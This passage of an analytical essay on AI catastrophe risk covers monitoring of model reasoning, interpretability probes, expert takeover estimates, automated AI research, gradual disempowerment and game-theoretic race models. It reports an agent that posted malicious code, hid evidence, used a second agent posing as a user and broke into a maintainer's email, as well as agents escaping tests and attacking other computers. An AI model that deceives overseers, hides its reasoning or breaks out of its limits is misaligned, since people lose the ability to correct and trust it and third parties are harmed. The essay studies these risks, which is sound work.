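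Newer models also write down less of their thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers have some control over monitorability through how they design and train their models. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how, after details of changes to Astra's architecture leaked, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hurried to correct misunderstandings that might have started a race to the bottom on monitorability.

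A model can also deceive the people who supervise it. Field recounts a case Christiano described from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Claude. An agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a human maintainer obstructed it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, used a second agent posing as a user to vouch for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

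### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model rather than the text it produces. If they could interpret those numbers reliably, a model could not hide a plan just by leaving it out of its written reasoning.

The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6 turns these numbers into text. They train two copies of the model they want to study. One describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions have to carry information about what the network was doing, but it does not directly reward truth or even readability. The descriptions were still readable and became more informative during training, and the team used independent methods to check what it found in the audit.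 AI agents with the tool were also better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that engineers train on examples of internal activity that they have labelled, for instance, as cheating or not cheating. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that cheating comes with a clear internal signal that the company's probes can detect in real time. Developers who use a probe have to assume that new misconduct will involve internal activity similar to their examples, because they can't label a kind of cheating that nobody has recognised.

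Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on the way to AGI. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

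Some researchers think this retreat is premature. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that the field misread early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense to researchers, but Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that 99–100% of them do with ordinary improvements to the design. The essay calls this a working hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right about single neurons, safety also requires knowing how they combine to produce a decision. At Hugging Face, nobody had this information. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had read the research model's internal activity, and the METR investigators could not query the model afterwards.

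### How hard researchers think the problem is

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written under the name evhub, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but remains very worried about future models.

Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, is more alarmed. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He puts it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. In an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few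 generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. His figures deserve weight because he helped invent the method whose limits he is describing, but they are one expert's judgement and can't be checked against past cases.

Optimists point to how much has gone right. Snider notes that AI reached superhuman research ability before it could act independently across much of the real world, which gives people some time to use it for safety. That order was luck, as Snider says, because developers were pursuing both abilities. Snider also argues that there has been no "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities extend to new areas but its alignment doesn't.

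*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* offers stronger evidence for optimism. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to invent ways of training another model out of ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass its safeguards. An agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and used public tests to improve the method. The best methods greatly reduced the faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise their own methods, which did worse than the best AI ones. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

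But the team chose faults that a test can measure. On tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but has not said, human reviewers could miss mistakes made by an AI doing the research. The experiment therefore gives more reason for optimism about known faults than about hidden ones.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that he has since called for coordinated pacing, which means deliberately slowing capabilities so that safety work and oversight can catch up.

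The wider disagreement is about whether present methods are the right kind. In an August debate that gustaf (2026) transcribed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the same disagreement divides views of Anthropic, whose record looks great to someone who thinks its approaches can solve the problem with enough care, and grim to someone who thinks the problem goes well beyond them.

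### The argument that developers are gambling

The case for calling this deliberate risk-taking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No known technique reliably keeps AI systems under control above some level of capability.
2. Frontier developers know this.
3. They are approaching that level.
4. So by going ahead they deliberately risk a catastrophe, even if their intentions are good.

Few people dispute that the first premise is true today. Optimists don't think it will stay true, because they expect each generation of models to help align the next. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, doubts that today's practical methods will carry over to superintelligence, but hopes they can produce a model that people would not be crazy to ask for a solution to alignment. People would still have to check the answer. A mathematical solution might be as easy to check as a proof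 of the Riemann hypothesis, but someone would first have to state the problem mathematically.

Good evidence supports the second premise, at least for senior researchers. Hubinger adapted the 2025 essay from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and thanked company co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah for their comments. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Pachocki considers alignment the core problem of AI research and thinks nobody is prepared for what is coming. Someone who sincerely considers the danger far-fetched could argue that there is nothing to know, but an executive who has publicly warned of the danger cannot use that defence.

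The third premise depends on forecasts. Pachocki expects AI systems to be improving themselves within a few years, and Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within one year if nobody slows down. Anthropic says that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building its successors. Sceptics can reply that automating research may not lead to superintelligence soon. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for control to fail, so developers could be closer to that point or further from it than they fear.

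Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on two more. One is that the chance of catastrophe is substantial, since a developer can know that a problem is unsolved and still think disaster very unlikely. The other is that developers will not stop in time. Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, so it could approach the dangerous level without crossing it. But the company would have to recognise that level using the tests and monitors described above. Christiano told Patel that developers' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

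A developer could also accept that building the system is a deliberate risk and still defend the decision. Going ahead might lower the total risk if a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system. A surgeon takes a similar risk by performing a dangerous operation on a patient who would probably die without it. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the rival would really do.

### Why safety needs time

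Safety research takes time. Carlsmith, who writes for himself and not for Anthropic, argues that developers fail if at any stage they lack the time to make the next generation of systems safe, however good their methods might eventually have become. He therefore says safety requires restraint in developing capabilities, along with technical progress and the ability to evaluate risks.

AI systems that do alignment research could shorten the time needed, but the same systems can speed up capabilities. Suppose a company needs 18 months to make its next model safe and 6 months to build it. If AI makes both kinds of work three times faster, the company needs 6 months for safety and 2 months for construction, so the model still arrives when a third of the safety work is done. Automation closes the gap only if it speeds up safety more than capabilities, or if the company waits. (Some models of an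 AI race assume that safety advances at a fixed speed, which makes the gap worse.)

A company with a lead over its competitors can wait without losing its place, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until the others catch up. A company can also drop out of the race and spend more on safety research that everyone can use, but the remaining developers will still pose the risk. Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint by a single actor can easily fall short, and also considers agreements and regulation.

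He also warns against assuming that rivals are bound to race. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its competitor does, but only 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too. If it expects the competitor to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for more power, so holding back can be the better choice even for a selfish country. The numbers are invented, and a government that does not believe in the danger would rush anyway.

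Restraint has its own dangers. Carlsmith worries most about international schemes that concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and about losing ground to authoritarian governments. Christiano argues that if developers with weak security slowed down later for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and overtake them. He thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which would take months and possibly a year, though he admits that few people share this view (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

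Carlsmith nevertheless disagrees that safety researchers should abandon technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. The extra time restraint provides is useful only if someone uses it to learn how to make AI systems safe.

### Can safety work increase the danger?

Feedback training is the usual example of safety research that sped up capabilities. Base models were awkward to use because they continued a text instead of answering a question. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, followed later that year and brought AI companies a mass market. One reply is that any company trying to sell a language model would soon have found a way to make it follow instructions. Developers also defend building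 powerful models by arguing that someone else would do it anyway, so anyone who accepts this argument for safety researchers should consider it for developers too.

Safety research can also mislead people about how much progress they are making. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a more powerful model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. Some of these tests may still be useful, since a more knowledgeable model may give fewer false answers, but their scores reveal little about whether safety is keeping pace with capabilities.

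Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher, turning a minor fall into a deadly one. By analogy, if AI is certain to fail at some point, safety measures postpone the failure until systems are more powerful and can do more harm. They present this as a puzzle, an argument whose conclusion is hard to believe but whose mistake is hard to find.

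Safety work that leads to stronger AI could do more harm than good even if failure is unlikely. Suppose that without safety work a weak system would fail and kill 10,000 people, while with it a far stronger system might fail and kill all eight billion. If only deaths count, safety work is worthwhile only when it reduces the chance of the larger failure to below 1 in 800,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anything could be so reliable, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and each improvement in reliability is harder to achieve than the last. Even if AI helps to improve safety as fast as it increases the danger, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

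Another reply is to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues answer that measures for doing this meet the same limits, and that undoing harm takes more precision than causing it. They concede that some measures both make an accident less likely and reduce its damage, like handles on a cliff that help a climber avoid a fall or slow one.

Others consider what happens after the first failure, since people might learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. The analogy seems weakest here, because a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas developers still have their models and knowledge after an AI failure. They can repair the fault, which is itself safety work, and carry on, as OpenAI did when it patched its systems in July and resumed testing two days later. Withholding safety measures would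 help only if an early disaster made people stop or slow down for a long time. The argument also gives no reason to oppose restraint on capabilities, because slower progress makes systems less powerful when they fail.

A more practical worry is that safety work removes the pressure to slow down. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI which seems safe will attract more funding and so progress faster. Some critics of alignment research expect that companies unable to align their current models would have to slow down. Halberstadt calls this naive, arguing that there is so much money in releasing models that companies would use superficial fixes that appear to work but fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. If that is right, abandoning alignment research would leave companies moving at much the same speed with worse safeguards. The worry is stronger for work that mainly makes a model easier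 to sell than for monitors and audits, which can also give a company reasons to delay a release.

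## Does every route to catastrophe pass through a risky decision?

The necessity claim fails if there is one plausible route to catastrophe on which everybody acted reasonably, given what they could have known. Such a route is hard to find when the danger comes from a single powerful AI system, because several people make decisions along the way and some of them are likely to see warnings. It is easier to find when the danger comes from thousands of AI systems with different owners.

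### The decisions before a loss of control

At least six kinds of decision come before a developer can lose control of a powerful system.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | What they can know at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Financing the computing power | Investors, lenders, company boards and sometimes governments | Public warnings and the developer's plans, but not how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave |
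| Setting the training objective | Researchers and engineers | Faults in earlier models and some weaknesses in the graders, but not every loophole |
| Granting autonomy and access | Research and product teams, and customers who connect the model to their own systems | The agent's permissions and its behaviour in tests, but not what it will try when a task goes badly |
| Using the model inside the company | Research leaders and security staff | Early test results and records of staff use, while outsiders may not know that the model exists |
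| Releasing the model | Senior executives, with advice from safety teams | The full test results, which cover only part of real use |
| Continuing after a warning | Whoever is on duty, then managers and executives | Specific evidence of a fault, which may be ambiguous or may never reach the people in charge |

People with the power to block more AI development tend to have less evidence about its dangers. An investor who refuses to fund a data centre can stop a developer from training any models there, but has no test results to go on. An engineer on duty may see records of an agent breaking its rules, but have authority over only one test. The staff on call at OpenAI were in a position much like the engineer's before the Hugging Face break-in.

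Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that developers can estimate a new model's capabilities fairly well from the computing power and labour they put in. Its inclination to misbehave is harder to predict and can change much more from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training can have large effects. An executive deciding on a release therefore can't rely on the previous model's good record.

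A disaster also requires safeguards to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence in which alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention all fail, and then people fail to recover. They stress that evidence for one failure does not establish the others. For nobody to be at fault, every safeguard would have to fail without anyone having had good reason to expect it. That was easier to imagine before the incidents of 2026, which gave every frontier developer public evidence that agents can break out of a test and attack other people's computers.

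### The decision to automate AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the research that produces more capable ones. Its effects can compound, since a better model can do better research and so help produce an even better model. Developers might then build a new generation of models before they understand the last one. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is on the way.

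Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

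AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose coding takes a fifth of a project's time, and the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for chips to run them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes 80% as long as before. But if AI does nine tenths of all the work ten times faster, the project takes only 19% as long. The speed-up can therefore stay small for years and then grow quickly as AI takes over the last slow tasks, so the October finding is less reassuring than it seems.

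On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term means AI systems help build their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging among their tasks. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October. Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep oversight of the process, and did not claim that it runs on its own. But AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

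Both accounts may be right, though they seem to conflict. Help with debugging and tuning could let a company launch products more often without speeding up the underlying research much. The October report also covered Argon, the first of the four models, while Kavukcuoglu was describing the whole series. Outside measurements are useful because a company has some reason to sound impressive in a newspaper interview and reassuring in a safety report.

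Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models at METR and found that the abilities relevant to this work are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If measurement keeps getting harder, the people who decide how much research to hand over will know less and less about the systems they are handing it to.

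How soon the decision becomes dangerous depends on the kind of help AI provides. Shah distinguishes AI as a tool, which makes researchers more productive, from AI as a population of new researchers that a company can copy at will. Tools can help without setting off explosive growth, as when chip designers moved from drawing circuits by hand to using design software. At the end of 2025, Shah thought AI was contributing mostly as a tool. He expected the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, and a full "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a rapidly increasing rate, to come years later.

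AI research could be automated without anyone deciding to automate all of it. A team might let AI fix bugs in January, run experiments overnight in April, choose the experiments in August and divide up the team's chips in December. Each step would save time and follow months in which the previous one had gone well. By the end of the year, the team would be reading summaries of research it no longer directed.

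A company can avoid this kind of drift by setting limits in advance. It could require a pause and a review if the share of code changes that involve a person falls below some level. How well such a limit works depends on how the company measures involvement, because a person who glances at a change and clicks "approve" might count as involved.

Some senior people in the industry have themselves signed a warning about automated AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the statement, whose signatories include co-founders and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it. An executive who signed this and then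 removed the last human checks would be taking a deliberate risk, but an engineer who let an agent run experiments overnight would not. If research drifted out of human control through steps like the engineer's, there might be no reckless decision behind it, although the executives could still be negligent for never having set a limit.

### Would developers stop after a clear warning?

In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that developers would probably avoid catastrophe without any special campaign to make them. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail disastrously. He thought researchers would then fix the underlying problem, much as they had begun extensive research on fairness after finding that AI systems treated people unfairly. He also thought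 developers would be careful, because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

Shah rejected a comparison with the nuclear arms race for the same reason. A state gains something from being able to destroy its rival with nuclear weapons, whereas an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. He estimated about a 90% chance that AI would not work against humanity and wipe it out, but called this figure extremely rough. The estimate depended heavily on AI progress being gradual. He guessed that the chance of doom would be around 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week.

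This was meant as a case for optimism, but it also supports the necessity claim. If small failures come first and careful developers respond to them, a catastrophe of this kind can happen only if someone ignores a warning or responds inadequately.

The prediction about warnings has held up well. Developers have seen models deceive, cheat and break into other companies' systems while the models were still too weak to do lasting damage. Progress has been fairly smooth too. Shah told Wiblin that he and the research group Epoch AI found steady improvement when they combined benchmark scores from 2020 onwards into a single measure. But future warnings may be harder to see. Shah's median estimate was that developers could rely on reading models' chains of thought for another four or five years, though newer models already write down less of their reasoning.

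It is less clear whether developers fix the underlying problem. In 2019 Shah disagreed with other researchers who expected companies to patch the surface fault, redeploy the system and hope for the best. OpenAI's quick patch and restart in July 2026, days before the Hugging Face break-in, look much like what those researchers predicted, although they happened in testing and not in a released product. OpenAI made larger changes after the agents had attacked another company.

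By 2025 Shah had a more complicated view of companies. He told Wiblin that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change made for safety can interfere with any of these, so a company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are quicker to update but can't solve every problem. Shah still considered catastrophic misalignment unlikely, and thought safety research could largely keep pace with automated capabilities research if companies devoted enough computing power to it. He was less hopeful about governance, because it takes different skills and the people who work on it may not want AI to do their work.

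A company can notice a problem, sincerely want to fix it and still take months to do so. The important decision is then whether to keep using the system in the meantime. This is one of the six decisions above, and the people who make it know about the fault.

Self-interest gives weaker protection than Shah's 2019 argument suggests. It would stop almost anyone from deploying a system that was certain to kill them, but people accept smaller risks to their own lives when the reward is large enough. NASA lost two Space Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, and astronauts kept volunteering. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might accept that personal risk for a fortune and a place in history. But a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and most of the eight billion neither agreed to the risk nor stand to gain as much from it.

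Shah also conceded that his argument about warnings leaves out one route. AI systems might gradually take over running the economy because they do it better than people, until people have little say in it. No system would have to deceive anyone for this to happen.

### Harm from many reasonable steps

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a small example of harm from systems that mostly did what their owners wanted. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm started a program on a volatile afternoon to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. The program was set to sell at a pace of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

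High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few real buyers were left. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

Selling that much without regard to price was arguably careless, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty in a US court to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel. People still dispute how much each of these contributed, but the size of the crash depended on how the programs reacted to one another, which none of their owners had chosen or could see. Critch and Russell point out that humans were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, and that this may not always be possible as AI spreads.

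Their story of a "production web" describes how people could lose that ability:

1. Software firms sell "management assistants" that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work.
2. One firm builds a version that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years software and robots can do almost any job. Goods become cheaper, life improves in most countries, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.
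3. Automated companies work faster, so they prefer to deal with one another. Companies that insist on employing people can't match their prices, and eventually automate or close.
4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing come to supply everything the others need. Together they can operate with no input from anyone outside the group.
5. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are harmful, they depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

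In the first three steps, people act sensibly by ordinary business standards. A manager buys a useful tool, and a board automates because the alternative is bankruptcy. Even a board that sees the danger has little reason not to automate. Suppose each of a hundred companies gains 5 units by automating, but each one that does so harms all hundred by 0.1 units each, because people lose some control over the economy. A company that automates gains 5 units and bears only 0.1 units of the harm it causes, so it is better off automating whatever the others do. If all of them automate, each gains 5 units and loses 10.

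Critch and Russell compare the later dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and so end up protecting the trees. They also compare it to people's dependence on the fossil fuel industry, which they built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate.

The story has a weakness as evidence that aligned AI could be dangerous, though, because the companies' systems are misaligned. They learn their goals by copying human executives, and those goals turn out to conflict with human survival. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. If the systems had been well aligned, a board could have asked its own system what was going on and told it to stop.

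### Why aligning each system would not be enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, makes an argument that does not depend on this failure. Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. If AI can replace people in most roles, that need disappears, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

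Companies pay workers because they need their labour, and produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, less income goes to workers and more demand can come from other companies. Each company that switches to AI is making an ordinary decision about costs.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even people without a vote have some power, because rulers need their cooperation. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies, and uses AI for administration and defence, has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Oil states are a partial comparison. Their rulers depend less on taxpayers, and many political scientists think this has made these states less democratic. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

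As AI systems write more of what people read and watch, and become their advisers and companions, culture could change in a similar way. Which ideas spread would then depend on what suits those systems and the companies that run them, as well as what suits people.

People who lose influence in one of these areas would normally try to recover it through another, for example by electing a government that regulates companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may fail if people's influence weakens in all three at once. Rich automated companies can influence both laws and public opinion, and a public that relies on AI for its information may not notice that it has lost influence.

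Solving alignment for each system would not prevent this, because alignment makes a system pursue what its own developers and users intend. Suppose a thousand companies each tell an AI to obtain a small exemption from a law that protects drinking water. Every system works honestly and within the law, and each exemption would be harmless on its own, but together the exemptions leave the water unprotected. No user wanted this result, even though every system did what its user intended. A system that refused would have been less aligned with its user in this narrow sense.

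Preventing such harm requires rules for the whole group of systems. Critch and Russell compare this with lead in food. A consumer can't detect the tiny amount in one meal, but lead builds up and damages mental health, so regulators test the food supply instead of relying on each buyer's judgement. The United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms when they wrote in 2023.

One good objection to the argument is that well-aligned AI systems could warn their users about where the economy is heading, help governments negotiate limits and check that others keep to them. This would remove much of the danger that comes from people not understanding what is happening. It would help less with conflicts of interest, because companies that profit from delay would have capable advisers of their own.

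People might also keep their influence without working. They could live on public payments or dividends, although most people own too little to live on dividends. Pensioners in many democracies are politically powerful although they no longer work. But these countries still depend on other people's work and taxes, and nobody knows whether voting and property rights would survive for long in a country that did not depend on its people's work or taxes.

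The argument also depends on the loss being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing authority to AI does not by itself make it so, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only if none of these still offers a realistic way back. A slow process gives people many chances to prevent that, and no society has yet gone through anything close to it. The route is therefore plausible, but the argument gives little idea of how likely it is.

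### Many decisions, none of them reckless

People make decisions throughout these scenarios. Managers buy the software, boards dismiss the staff, and legislators pass or delay laws. But the necessity claim holds only if at least one of these decisions is reckless or negligent.

A catastrophe may not require any single risky decision if the risk is spread over enough people. Suppose a million managers each hand some authority to an AI system, and each independently adds a chance of one in two million that people permanently lose control. The total risk is about 39%, yet no manager could measure their own contribution or make a noticeable difference by refusing.

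A defender of the necessity claim can reply that someone ought to be monitoring the combined effect of individual decisions. Governments exist partly to deal with harms that no individual can prevent, and a government that ignored clear evidence of this one would be at fault. This is a good reply, and it gets stronger as the argument becomes better known, since a minister who has read about gradual disempowerment has less excuse than one who held office before anyone had described it. But governments could take the evidence seriously, negotiate in good faith and still fail to agree on limits in time, because each might reasonably refuse to restrict its own economy while others carried on.

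The necessity claim is therefore much stronger for a sudden loss of control over a frontier model than for a gradual loss of control over the economy. A few companies make most of the decisions that could lead to a sudden loss, and they already have warnings, so it would be surprising if none of their decisions were reckless or negligent. A gradual loss would also depend on human decisions at every stage, but there might be no single reckless decision by any identifiable person.

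## What do mathematical models of an AI race show?

Even when a few identifiable people make the risky decisions, competition may give them strong reasons to go ahead. Economists and other researchers use game theory to work out when this happens. They specify the players, the choices each player has and how much each player values each outcome. Then they look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

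A mathematical model of an AI race can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they are true. These models differ on whether fear of disaster slows the race. Much of the difference comes from different assumptions about what happens if one player holds back.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has these parts:

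- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
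- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the second team lets the leader win with safety s, its expected gain is s(1 − e). To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected gain would then also be just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

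With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 80%. The most capable team still wins, but it takes a large risk because a weaker team could otherwise win by taking an even larger one.

More teams usually make this worse. The gap between the best two tends to be smaller, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability also take more risks when there are more competitors, because a team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, and with five teams it expects to win only one time in five.

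More information can raise the danger too. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that don't know where they stand in the race all choose the same level of safety. Once they know, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions, and a weak team may gamble.

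When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can also make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

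This model's results are biased towards danger because it assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, even if the disaster would kill everyone. Players who regard a disaster as far worse than losing would probably be more cautious.

### When a larger disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this expectation can be wrong. In Tan's model, two players each decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is not safe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The player who comes second gets a share S of the prize. The two can expect:

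- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with coming second. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". A player prefers to go first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

The first player expects to profit from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), and this threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

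Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 9, the chance of safety is 90% and each player loses 1,000 in a disaster. Players will then rush to deploy for any prize above 10, although deploying is a good bet only above 121. If each player would lose 10,000 instead, the second threshold rises to 1,121 and the first stays at 10. The suicide region between them grows because more of the deployments players would have made anyway are now bad bets, not because players are keener to deploy.

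Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so waiting avoids the disaster, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't reduce the risk in an AGI race, because the other player deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster.

### How much danger one more racer adds

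In an invented example, two equally capable labs can each race for a prize worth 100 or abstain. Each would lose 1,000 in a disaster, whether or not it raced. If one lab races alone, the risk of disaster is 10%. If both race and no disaster occurs, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize. The table shows one lab's expected payoffs.

| This lab's choice | If the rival abstains | If the rival races |
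|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −100 |
| Race, when a second racer adds no risk | −10 | −55 |
| Race, when a second racer raises the risk to 15% | −10 | −107.5 |

Suppose the rival will race regardless. A lab that abstains has no chance of the prize and a 10% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected payoff is −100. If it joins without adding any risk, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55, which is 45 points better. If the loss from a disaster were ten times as large, both payoffs would fall by 900, and joining would still be better by 45 points.

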